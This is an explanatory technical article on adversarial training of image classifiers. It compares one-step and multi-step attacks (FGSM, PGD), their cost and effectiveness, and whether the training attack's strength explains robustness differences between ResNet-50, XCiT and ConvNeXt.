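# Attack strength during adversarial training as an explanation of why some models become more robust

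## Adversarial training and the two explanations of robustness

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. An algorithm alters each training input so that the model is likely to get it wrong, and the model then learns from the altered input instead of the original. Most research on the method concerns image classifiers, where it has outlasted many defences that stronger attacks later broke. However, networks of about the same size can have quite different levels of robustness after adversarial training, and nobody has fully settled why.

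### Adversarial examples and the budget

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a model gets it wrong. Without the limit, an attacker could repaint a picture of a dog as a picture of a cat. Researchers call the limit the perturbation budget and write it as ε. For images, it usually applies to each pixel value separately. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, the standard budget is 4/255 of the brightness range. Digital images store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so an attacker can change a value of 100 to anything from 96 to 104, which a person will hardly notice.

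In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an explanation of why such small changes do damage. They started with a linear classifier, which multiplies each of its *n* input values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts every value by ε, each in the direction of its weight's sign, moves the sum by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. An ImageNet picture at the usual resolution has 150,528 values, so at ε = 4/255 the sum moves by roughly 2,400 times the average size of a weight. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same attack to work.

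Ordinary training offers no protection against adversarial attacks. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) tested two ordinarily trained networks that classified about 77% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly. Attacks at 4/255 reduced the accuracy of both networks to 0%.

### The min-max objective

The standard statement of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote it as one problem nested inside another:

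$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, *x* an input, *y* its correct label, δ the perturbation and *S* the set of perturbations the budget allows. *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and 𝔼 is the average over the data.

The attacker performs the inner maximization, searching for the allowed perturbation with the highest loss while the weights stay fixed. The learner then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss, which is the outer minimization. In practice, the attacker perturbs each batch of images against the current weights, and the learner updates the weights on the perturbed batch before moving to the next one. If the loss stays small even at the inner maximum, no perturbation within the budget can fool the model.

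Finding the exact inner maximum for a deep network takes too much computation, so training instead uses whatever perturbation an attack produces.

The cheapest such attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by the full budget in that direction:

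$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) finds the exact worst-case perturbation if the loss is a linear function of the input, and it also does so for logistic regression. For more curved losses, its perturbation is a guess at the worst case, but it was still useful for training in 2014. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on an even mix of clean and FGSM-perturbed images of handwritten digits, and its error rate on FGSM examples dropped from 89.4% to 17.9%.

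Projected gradient descent with *k* steps, or PGD-*k*, takes smaller steps of size α and looks at the gradient again after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection Π brings the image back inside the budget whenever a step has left it. With the per-pixel budget, this means clipping each pixel to its allowed range. In the earlier example of a pixel with value 100, FGSM changes it to 96 or 104, or leaves it at 100 if its gradient is exactly zero. PGD with steps of one brightness level might move it to 101, then 102, then back to 101 because changes elsewhere in the image have flipped the sign of the gradient.

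PGD often begins at a random point inside the budget. FGSM with a random start is the same as PGD-1, and papers use both names. Large-scale adversarial training mostly uses few-step attacks, with one to three steps, because each step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. Multi-step attacks, with about seven steps or more, are common in testing, where 100 or more steps are not unusual.

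### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a stated attack at a stated budget. Measured robust accuracy depends on the strength of the attack as well as on the model. An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so the measured value is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

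AutoAttack is the usual way to keep that bound tight. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced it as a set of four attacks with fixed settings. An image counts as robust only if the model withstands all four. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve the step size when progress stalls, and they differ in the loss they try to raise. The third, FAB, also uses gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead queries the model up to 5,000 times. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Nearly all were less robust than the original papers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10%.

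Many of these overestimates are due to gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead the attacker and make the model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein give an example. They took a published model whose gradients were zero for almost every pixel, which left PGD with almost nothing to follow, and divided its output scores by a constant. PGD then found many more adversarial examples, even though the division changed none of the model's decisions. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists other causes of gradient masking, including defences that add randomness to the network or its input. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) still counts gradient masking among the most common reasons why defences that seemed effective are later broken.

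Adversarial training can itself cause gradient masking. If the training attack takes only one step, a model can reach a low loss in two ways. It can become robust, so that no nearby input causes a high loss, or it can change its loss surface so that the single step finds a harmless perturbation while harmful ones remain nearby. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) describes this second, degenerate solution and reports that one-step training did lead networks to weaken the attack. The strength of the training attack therefore depends partly on the training itself.

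### Four network designs

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet, the oldest of the handful of designs in the debate's central comparison. The ResNet is a convolutional network, which slides small filters (mostly 3×3 pixels) across the image. It also adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, and these shortcuts make very deep networks easier to train. ResNet-50, with 50 layers and about 25 million parameters, became a standard reference model.

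The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts an image into square patches and lets every patch draw information from every other through an operation called self-attention. Convolutional networks have the relationship between neighbouring pixels built into each layer, whereas a vision transformer has to learn most of it from data.

*XCiT* (El-Nouby, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced a vision transformer variant whose attention operates across feature channels instead of patches, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of patches rather than its square. Because this leaves patches with little direct interaction, the model also uses small convolutions to connect neighbouring patches. The version relevant here, XCiT-S12, has 26 million parameters.

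*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) introduced ConvNeXt, a ResNet changed piece by piece to resemble a transformer, with patches at the input, larger 7×7 filters and fewer activation functions, but no attention. Before any design changes, replacing the ResNet's old training recipe with a modern one raised its clean accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. Comparisons between designs therefore have to account for differences in training.

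### The puzzle

Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, adversarially trained XCiT and ConvNeXt on ImageNet and compared them with the ResNet-50 of Bai and colleagues. All three models trained against a one-step attack with a budget of 4/255.

| Model | Parameters | Billion operations per image | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
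|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 25M | 4.11 | 67.38% | 35.51% |
| XCiT-S12 | 26M | 4.82 | 72.34% | 41.78% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 29M | 4.50 | 71.64% | 44.44% |

GELU is an activation function, the non-linear function that a network applies between its layers. It is a smooth substitute for the more common ReLU, which has a kink at zero. The choice matters a good deal, since Bai and colleagues got only 26.41% from the same ResNet-50 with ReLU. But XCiT and ConvNeXt also use GELU, so the activation function cannot explain the gap of six to nine points between them and the ResNet in the table. Size does not obviously explain the gap either, and attention clearly does not, because the most robust of the three models has none.

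The comparison is imperfect because Bai and colleagues tested on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, whereas Debenedetti and colleagues used a subset of 5,000. With 5,000 images, the standard error is about 0.7 points, which is too small to explain the gap. Gradient masking would be a more serious problem, and Debenedetti and colleagues checked for it in XCiT-S12. The model's robust accuracy fell steadily to about zero as they enlarged the budget, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients, did not succeed on any image that had survived the other attacks. One would expect both results if the gradients were not masked.

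The training recipe is the bigger complication. Bai and colleagues used a conventional ResNet recipe, while XCiT and ConvNeXt were trained with a new one that had light data augmentation (few artificial changes to the training images), strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and a budget that grew gradually over the first ten epochs, or passes through the data. Under the usual transformer recipe, with heavy augmentation, XCiT-S12 reached only 28.70%, well below the ResNet, and ConvNeXt-T failed to train. The change of recipe therefore changed XCiT's score by 13 points, about twice the gap between XCiT and the ResNet. An explanation of the table has to account for the effect of the recipe as well as the differences between designs.

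### Two causal claims

Suppose that training uses a *k*-step attack and that δₖ is the perturbation this attack finds. The learner then never works on the true inner maximum. It minimizes the left-hand side of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta_k, y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

while robustness depends on the right-hand side. How far apart the two sides lie depends on the shape of the loss around each image, which in turn depends on the model.

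The attack-strength explanation, proposed by Debenedetti and colleagues, attributes differences in robustness to how close the training attack comes to the worst case. According to this explanation, the design and training recipe give some models a loss surface on which a single gradient step comes close to the worst case, so those models train on harder examples and hold up better against AutoAttack. In support, Debenedetti and colleagues compared one-step with 200-step attacks during training and found a smaller difference between them in the more robust models. If the explanation is right, a ResNet-50 trained on equally hard examples should make up much of its deficit in robustness.

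If the architecture explanation is right, it would not, because some designs learn or generalize better from adversarial examples of any given strength. They may fit the perturbed training images more closely, or what they learn may carry over better to new images. Mądry and colleagues gave some reason to think so in 2017, well before XCiT existed. They found that a network needs much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images, and a stronger attack during training does not make up for too little capacity.

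The two claims are compatible. Debenedetti and colleagues themselves say that a design can act on the outer problem, the inner problem or both. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) had already argued in *Smooth Adversarial Training* that a smooth activation function helps with both, because it gives the attacker better gradients for finding perturbations and the learner better gradients for updating the weights. The two problems also affect each other, because each attack runs against the learner's latest weights. A design that solves the outer problem well may therefore change how easy the inner problem is. Some of XCiT's six-point lead could come from harder examples and some from better learning, and the split may differ for ConvNeXt.

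If attack strength is the main cause of greater robustness, engineers can keep an existing design and improve the training attack with more steps, better-chosen step sizes or cleaner gradients. A ranking of designs that were all trained against one-step attacks would then partly reflect how well each design suits that weak attack, and it could change under a stronger one. If attack strength contributes little, extra attack steps mostly waste computation, and making a ResNet-50 more robust requires changing its architecture.

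## How attacks with few and many steps differ in strength and cost

A few-step attack is weaker than a multi-step one only where the loss curves within the perturbation budget. The more it curves, the more an attacker can gain by recomputing the gradient between steps.

### When one step reaches the maximum

Let *g* be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, taken at the clean image. For any perturbation δ,

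$$L(x+\delta) = L(x) + g\cdot\delta + R(\delta)$$

The first two terms on the right are the linear prediction, and *R* is its error. Changing pixel value *i* by δᵢ adds *g*ᵢδᵢ to the prediction. The prediction is therefore largest when every δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as *g*ᵢ. FGSM takes this step, which raises the prediction by ε‖*g*‖₁, where ‖*g*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. If *R* is zero for every perturbation within the budget, FGSM solves the inner maximization exactly.

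If *R* is not zero, its size limits how much FGSM can miss. Suppose that *R* never exceeds γ in absolute value within the budget. The loss at FGSM's perturbation is then at least *L*(*x*) + ε‖*g*‖₁ − γ, and the loss at any other allowed perturbation is at most *L*(*x*) + ε‖*g*‖₁ + γ. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\max_{\delta\in S} L(x+\delta) - L(x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}}) \le 2\gamma$$

The number γ measures local linearity as the gap between the loss near an input and the linear prediction from its gradient. A small γ guarantees that a one-step attack is effective, but a large γ does not always mean the attack is weak, because the prediction can be wrong about the size of the loss and still right about which way to move each pixel.

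An example with two pixels shows where the gap comes from. Let *a* and *b* be the changes to the two pixels, each limited to between −1 and 1, and let the loss be

$$L = 1 + a + 0.2b - 0.5ab$$

Because of the product term, the effect of each pixel depends on the other. At the clean image, where *a* = *b* = 0, the gradient is (1, 0.2). Both entries are positive, so FGSM raises both pixels by the full budget and reaches a loss of 1.7. PGD with a step size of 0.5 starts in the same direction but then turns:

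| Steps taken | *a* | *b* | Loss | Slope in *b* at this point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.475 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.5 | 2.15 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 2.3 | – |

After one step the slope in *b* has changed sign, so PGD brings *b* back down while *a* continues to its limit. The loss is linear in each pixel separately, so its maximum is at one of the four corners. The corners have losses of 1.7, 2.3, 0.7 and −0.7, so the maximum is 2.3, and FGSM reaches only 1.7, which is 26% lower. Without the product term, one full step reaches the maximum of 2.2, and PGD cannot increase the loss further.

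Mądry and colleagues saw the same behaviour in real networks in 2017. They traced the loss on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, as they moved from a clean image towards its adversarial versions. Close to the clean image, the FGSM direction sometimes raised the loss faster than the PGD direction. Near the edge of the budget, PGD always reached the higher loss. Some PGD perturbations even pointed against the gradient at the clean image, as *b* does in the example. With smaller budgets, the loss was often linear enough for FGSM to find adversarial images close to PGD's.

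In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) found the same dependence on the budget in a Swin transformer, a vision transformer that computes attention within local windows. The perturbations from FGSM and PGD-7 differed more in direction as the budget grew.

Adding more steps to an attack brings diminishing returns. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss levelled off after a small number of PGD steps. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The resulting perturbations were far apart and nearly at right angles to one another, but their losses were very similar. This is the main reason for using the loss from a long PGD run as an estimate of the true maximum loss, though restarts cannot rule out an isolated maximum that gradients do not lead to.

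### Why the step size matters

The number of steps alone does not determine the strength of an attack. In the two-pixel example, four steps can do worse than one:

| Attack | Final *a*, *b* | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 1 (FGSM) | 1, 1 | 1.7 |
| Four steps of 0.1 | 0.4, 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Four steps of 0.25 | 1, 0 | 2.0 |
| Four steps of 0.5 | 1, −1 | 2.3 |

With four steps of 0.1, PGD can move each pixel by at most 0.4, which is well inside the budget. Steps of 0.25 can just reach the edge if they all go in the same direction. But *b* has to rise and then come back, and PGD runs out of steps halfway. Very long steps can overshoot. If the loss in one pixel peaks at 0.3, steps of size 1 from a clean value of 0 jump back and forth between 0 and 1 and never come near the peak. Two of the attacks in AutoAttack halve their step size during the run for this reason.

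In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) attacked a small neural network that detects intrusions in network traffic. They averaged its accuracy over ten budgets from 0 to 0.30, measured in standard deviations of each feature. A lower average means a stronger attack. FGSM reduced the average to 0.713, while ten steps of PGD reduced it to 0.761 with a step size of 0.01 and to 0.679 with a step size of 0.05. PGD with the smaller step size was probably weaker than FGSM because ten steps of 0.01 cover a distance of at most 0.10, and six of the ten budgets were larger than that. This explanation is simpler than the one Rajhans and Khawarev give, which is clipping at small budgets.

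In common settings, the attack's steps add up to more than the distance from the clean image to the edge of the budget. For their CIFAR-10 networks, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, a total of 1.75 times that distance. Comparisons between "PGD-1" and "PGD-3" training also have to give the step sizes, because otherwise a lack of improvement from the extra steps may only mean that the steps were too short.

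### What a weak attack does to the weight update

When the learner updates the weights on a perturbed image, it treats the perturbation as a constant. But the worst perturbation changes with the weights, so it is not obvious that such an update lowers the worst-case loss, φ(θ) = max *L*(θ, *x*+δ, *y*). Mądry and colleagues justified the update with Danskin's theorem, a result from 1967. If the weights move in a direction *h*, the theorem gives the slope of the worst-case loss as

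$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \sup_{\delta \in \delta^*(\theta)} h \cdot \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here δ\*(θ) is the set of perturbations that reach the maximum, and the supremum is the steepest slope among them. If there is only one maximizer, the worst-case loss has an ordinary gradient, equal to the gradient of the loss at that maximizer. The learner can then treat the perturbation as a constant. The theorem does not guarantee this for a perturbation that is not a maximizer.

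The two-pixel example shows how an update can go wrong without that guarantee. Suppose that the number in front of the product is a weight *c* that the learner can change, so that

$$L = 1 + a + 0.2b - c\,ab$$

with *c* = 0.5 at the start. The product does not affect the gradient at the clean image, so FGSM chooses the corner (1, 1) whatever the value of *c*. The loss there is 2.2 − *c*, and the learner can lower it by raising *c*. But the loss at the true worst case, (1, −1), is 1.8 + *c*. An update from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the training loss from 1.7 to 1.6 and raises the worst-case loss from 2.3 to 2.4. It also makes the loss surface more curved, so FGSM falls even further short on the next round. Catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse after which a model resists one-step attacks but not multi-step ones, looks like an extreme case of the same process.

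A poor solution to the inner maximization problem can also stop training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example in which the gradient at the wrong point is zero, so the weights do not change.

Real training falls between these failures and the ideal. PGD usually ends at a local maximum, and Mądry and colleagues pointed out that the theorem still applies to a smaller region in which that local maximum is the highest point, so the update makes progress against perturbations in that region, though not necessarily against all of them. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply when the attack is approximate, but defends adversarial training because it works well in practice.

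Even a perfect attack does not guarantee that the model's update lowers the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues had concluded from Danskin's theorem that a step against the gradient at any loss-maximizing perturbation would lower it. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproved this with a counterexample in which the worst-case loss rises however small the learning rate.

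A gradient step can increase the worst-case loss when two perturbations tie for the maximum. Suppose both have a loss of 1, and changing two weights by *u* and *v* changes their losses to 1 + *u* + 2*v* and 1 + *u* − 2*v*. If training has found only the first perturbation, a gradient step with learning rate η sets *u* = −η and *v* = −2η. The first loss falls to 1 − 5η, but the second rises to 1 + 3η and becomes the worst case. Decreasing *u* alone would have reduced both losses. The original proof showed only that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient. At a tie, the worst-case loss has a kink, so it can also rise in the opposite direction.

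Minimizing a maximum tends to produce such ties. In the two-pixel example, a learner with perfect attacks would lower *c* to 0.2, where the corners (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have a loss of 2.0.

Latorre and colleagues proposed a remedy that uses several adversarial examples for each image. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the method as looking for the combination of their gradients that gives the steepest descent. In the example with two tied perturbations, an equal mix of the two gradients leaves only the change in *u*, which lowers both losses. On CIFAR-10, the method raised robustness faster than PGD training early in training for networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalization (a layer that rescales its inputs using the statistics of each batch). Ordinary PGD training still did better for networks with ReLU and batch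 normalization, and Latorre and colleagues write that current theory cannot explain why.

Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, show that the outer minimization can be hard even when the inner one is trivial. They study logistic regression, for which the inner maximum has an exact formula. With weights *w* and a label *y* of 1 or −1, it is

$$\max_{\delta \in S} L = \ln\!\big(1 + e^{-y\,w\cdot x \,+\, \varepsilon\|w\|_1}\big)$$

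The learner needs no attack algorithm here because it can minimize the formula directly. Yet for any number of training steps, Feng and Paudice construct a dataset on which gradient descent with a large constant learning rate stays a fixed distance above the lowest possible loss. Theory therefore gives good reason to avoid very weak attacks, but it does not predict how much robustness another attack step will add.

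### How far the linear prediction holds in real networks

Whether one step is enough at a budget of 4/255 depends on how linear trained networks are over changes of that size. Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues published the most detailed measurements so far in *How Local Is Local Enough?* (November 2026). They studied image encoders, which are networks without their final classification layer. An encoder produces an embedding, a list of numbers that describes an image. They altered 1,000 ImageNet pictures along fixed directions and recorded the smallest change at which the embedding differed from its linear prediction by more than 10%, in either size or direction. They measured these changes in gray levels, where one gray level is a typical change of 1/255 per pixel value.

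In seven encoders without adversarial training, the linear range was very short, with medians along random directions between 0.05 and 0.31 gray levels. An FGSM step at 4/255 changes almost every pixel value by four gray levels, more than ten times the largest of these medians. The range was even shorter in the direction to which each encoder was most sensitive.

Szymkowiak and colleagues conclude that adversarial training shrinks the linear prediction without extending the range over which it holds. In one set of ResNet-50 models, trained with budgets that limit the overall length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel, the median range stayed between 0.20 and 0.23 gray levels across budgets, while the average squared length of the linear prediction shrank by a factor of about 1,700.

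That conclusion does not carry over fully to per-pixel budgets, which are the ones at issue in the comparison of ResNet-50, XCiT and ConvNeXt. Up to 4/255, per-pixel adversarial training made the range longer in all three designs that Szymkowiak and colleagues tested:

| Encoder | Median linear range without adversarial training | With adversarial training at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.23 gray levels | 0.38 gray levels |
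| ConvNeXt-T | 0.13 gray levels | 0.42 gray levels |
| ViT-S/16 (a small vision transformer) | 0.23 gray levels | 0.77 gray levels |

Even the longest of these ranges covers less than a fifth of the budget, but the measurements do not rule out a one-step attack at 4/255 that comes close to the maximum. They concern embeddings and mostly random directions, whereas the strength of an attack depends on the loss along the attacker's own path. FGSM also does not need an accurate prediction, because it succeeds as long as the sign of each gradient entry points towards the worst case. If the product term in the two-pixel example were −0.1*ab* instead of −0.5*ab*, the linear prediction for a full step would still be wrong (2.2 instead of 2.1), but the step would land exactly on the maximum.

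Szymkowiak and colleagues found something similar when they examined ODIN, a method for spotting images unlike the training data. ODIN moves an image by 0.357 gray levels along the sign of a gradient, much as FGSM does, but it uses the gradient of a confidence score. In four classifiers without adversarial training, the score typically changed by only 31% to 64% of the predicted amount, but it moved in the predicted direction for at least 97.8% of the images. Nobody has shown that the signs remain as reliable over a step eleven times as long.

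Their results for DeepFool show that the attack typically needs more steps when its first step goes far beyond the linear range. DeepFool repeatedly replaces the classifier with its linear prediction and moves the image just past the nearest predicted class boundary. If the prediction were correct, the first step would always change the label, but it did so for only 8.5% to 39.4% of the images, depending on the classifier. DeepFool typically needed one step when the first step lay within the linear range, and three or four when the first step was more than ten times as long as the range.

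A network's design does not fix its linear range. The ranges of ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-T and a small vision transformer differed by a factor of about 50 before training, but by a factor of only 1.3 after ordinary training. The similar values for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T at 4/255 are also evidence against the idea that ConvNeXt is more robust because its loss is straighter. This is only weak evidence, because different research groups trained the two models with different recipes, and the measurements do not concern the loss.

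### The cost of extra steps

Each attack step requires a forward and a backward pass, and updating the weights requires one more of each. Training with a *k*-step attack therefore takes about *k* + 1 forward and backward passes per update, compared with one for standard training. By this count, FGSM doubles the computation needed for training and PGD-7 multiplies it by eight.

The measured times are somewhat lower. Zhao and Bagchi fine-tuned a Swin transformer for 40 epochs on Caltech256, a collection of photographs of objects. Standard fine-tuning took 2.26 hours, fine-tuning with FGSM took about 3.85 hours (1.7 times as long), and fine-tuning with PGD-7 took 13.50 hours (six times as long).

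A likely explanation is that an attack step takes less computation than a weight update. The backward pass of an update computes gradients for both the weights and the signals between layers, while an attack can skip the weight gradients. As a rule of thumb, an attack step therefore takes two thirds as much computation as an update. Training with *k* steps would then take 1 + 2*k*/3 times as long as standard training, or 5.7 times for PGD-7 and 1.7 times for FGSM, close to what Zhao and Bagchi measured.

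Older timings fit the same pattern. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of steps:

| Attack steps | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 435 |
| 3 | 785 |
| 5 | 1,140 |
| 10 | 2,027 |

Each additional attack step added about 177 minutes, again close to two thirds of the roughly 258 minutes that everything other than the attack took.

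These ratios apply to a fixed number of updates, but adversarial training often needs more updates as well. Zheng and colleagues' ordinary training on CIFAR-10 took 55 minutes, and their ten-step adversarial training took 37 times as long. Weight updates account for part of the difference. They took 214 minutes in the adversarial run, which suggests that it ran for about four times as many epochs.

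Training fewer weights does not make adversarial training much faster. When Zhao and Bagchi trained only the last layer of the Swin transformer, standard training took 0.71 hours, but training with PGD-7 took 11.98 hours. Each attack step has to backpropagate through the whole network to reach the pixels, no matter how few weights are being trained.

### Reusing perturbations across epochs

An attack can become stronger without taking more steps per epoch if it continues from where an earlier one stopped. In ordinary adversarial training, the attack restarts from the clean image in every epoch and discards the previous perturbation. Zheng and colleagues observed that the weights usually change little between neighbouring epochs, so a perturbation that fools the model in one epoch usually fools it in the next. Their method, ATTA, therefore stores the perturbation for each image and starts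 from it in the following epoch. One step per epoch over ten epochs then resembles a single ten-step attack, except that the weights change slightly between steps.

An attack that takes only one step per epoch can match a multi-step attack if each epoch starts from the previous epoch's perturbations. On CIFAR-10, ten epochs of single steps reached the same loss as a 12-step PGD attack (PGD-12). On handwritten digits, 40 epochs matched PGD-35. ATTA, which carries perturbations over in this way, took about two hours with a single step on CIFAR-10 to reach robustness comparable to that of conventional adversarial training, which took 33 hours.

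Data augmentation crops and flips each image differently in every epoch, so a perturbation stored in one epoch doesn't line up with the image in the next. ATTA therefore undoes the transformation before storing the perturbation. Early in training, the weights also change too quickly for old perturbations to remain useful, so ATTA discards them at regular intervals and starts again.

Free adversarial training, which Zheng and colleagues used as a comparison, saves computation in another way. It computes gradients for both the weights and the pixels in a single backward pass. It trains on each batch several times in a row, each time using one set of gradients to update the weights and the other to strengthen the perturbation. It also runs proportionally fewer epochs, so the total computation stays close to that of standard training.

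In *MemLoss*, Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) also reuse old perturbations, but they leave the current attack unchanged and add a loss term to train on adversarial examples from previous epochs. In a small two-dimensional problem, they found that an epoch of training against new adversarial examples could move the decision boundary so that the previous epoch's examples fooled the model again. Latorre and colleagues identified much the same weakness in a single weight update.

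ATTA matters to the attack-strength explanation because it separates attack strength from the number of steps. If two models both train with one attack step per update, but only one keeps its perturbations between epochs, they may train on examples of very different difficulty.

### Local linearity as a common cause

Even with the same number of steps, the same step size and the same starting point, an attack can be close to the worst case on one model and far from it on another. Mądry and colleagues measured this on a single architecture, a wide ResNet for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255:

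| Training | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.7% | 3.5% | 29.2 points |
| Adversarial (PGD-7) | 56.1% | 45.8% | 10.3 points |

FGSM was a much better substitute for PGD-20 on the adversarially trained network. An attack's effectiveness therefore depends as much on the model's loss surface, which training changes, as on the attack itself. An effective attack may be a result of successful adversarial training as well as a cause of it.

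Local linearity makes the causes still harder to separate. The expansion that limits how much FGSM can miss also limits the worst-case loss itself:

$$\max_{\delta\in S} L(x+\delta) \le L(x) + \varepsilon\|g\|_1 + \gamma$$

A smaller γ tightens both limits. If a smooth activation function or a gentler training recipe made the loss surface more linear, one-step attacks would come closer to the maximum, and the upper limit on the worst-case loss would fall. Robustness and attack effectiveness could therefore rise together even if the harder training examples contributed nothing. To make networks more robust, some researchers have directly penalized curvature or the error of the linear prediction during training.

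However, an effective attack is not enough to make a model robust. FGSM finds the exact worst case for every logistic regression model, yet some of these models are robust and others are very fragile, depending on how large ‖*w*‖₁ is compared with the margin by which the model classifies its inputs correctly. The models differ in the steepness of their loss, which the term ε‖*g*‖₁ measures and γ does not.

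*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) reports a similar result from a small experiment. Durgule trained a network with two convolutional layers on pictures of clothing, once without adversarial examples and twice with PGD-20 at different budgets. He then measured how closely the gradients at successive attack steps agreed in direction, as they should on a straight loss surface. The two adversarially trained versions scored about the same, but their robust accuracies differed substantially. The network was tiny, and gradient agreement only indirectly measures how close a one-step attack comes to the maximum loss. Still, the result suggests that the straightness of a model's loss is not a reliable guide to its robustness.

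## Measurements of attack strength across architectures and recipes

Debenedetti and colleagues arrived at the attack-strength explanation late in their work, while trying to explain why their training recipe worked. If the explanation was right, few-step attacks should work better on their most robust models than on a ResNet-50 or on an XCiT trained in the usual way.

### A measure of attack effectiveness

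To compare models, Debenedetti and colleagues defined the effectiveness of a *k*-step attack as

$$d_k = \frac{L(\theta, x+\delta_k, y) - L(\theta, x+\delta_{\text{ref}}, y)}{L(\theta, x+\delta_{\text{ref}}, y)}$$

Here δₖ is the perturbation that the *k*-step attack finds, and δ_ref is the perturbation from a much longer reference attack, PGD-200, called the oracle. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If the short attack does as well as the reference attack, *d*ₖ is zero. Usually the short attack does worse, and *d*ₖ is negative.

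Two invented models show how the measure works:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss after PGD-1 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Loss after PGD-200 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| *d*₁ | (1.8 − 2.0) / 2.0 = −0.10 | (2.4 − 3.2) / 3.2 = −0.25 |

One attack step reaches 90% of the reference loss on model A but only 75% on model B, so the attack is more effective on A, even though the perturbed images have a higher loss on B. Because a less robust model can easily have the higher training loss, "harder" training examples in the attack-strength explanation has to mean examples closer to the worst case for the model being trained.

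### Checking the reference attack

The measure depends on PGD-200 coming close to the true maximum of the loss. Debenedetti and colleagues checked this on 32 ImageNet images, using adversarially trained XCiT-S12 and ResNet-50 models. They ran PGD with 1, 5, 10, 50, 100, 200 and 500 steps, adjusted the step size to the number of steps, and repeated every run from 20 random starting points. On both models the loss stopped rising by about 100 steps, and the 20 runs ended at very similar losses. When they ran PGD-500 with a relatively large step size, again from 20 starting points, the loss converged after a few steps.

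These checks make it unlikely that a longer run of PGD would find many more adversarial examples, but a different attack might, and some of the paper's other results suggest that one does. Against XCiT-M12, a larger XCiT with 46 million parameters, PGD-10 left an accuracy of 51.50% on 5,000 images. APGD-CE, the AutoAttack version of PGD that raises the same cross-entropy loss, left 47.58% on the same images with 100 steps and five restarts. Extra PGD steps would hardly have closed the gap, since PGD-100 lowered the model's accuracy on the full validation set by only 0.18 points more than PGD-10 did. Plain PGD therefore seems to have missed adversarial examples for about 4% of the images. Debenedetti and colleagues give no such comparison for ResNet-50, so the reference attack may fall short by a similar amount there, or by less.

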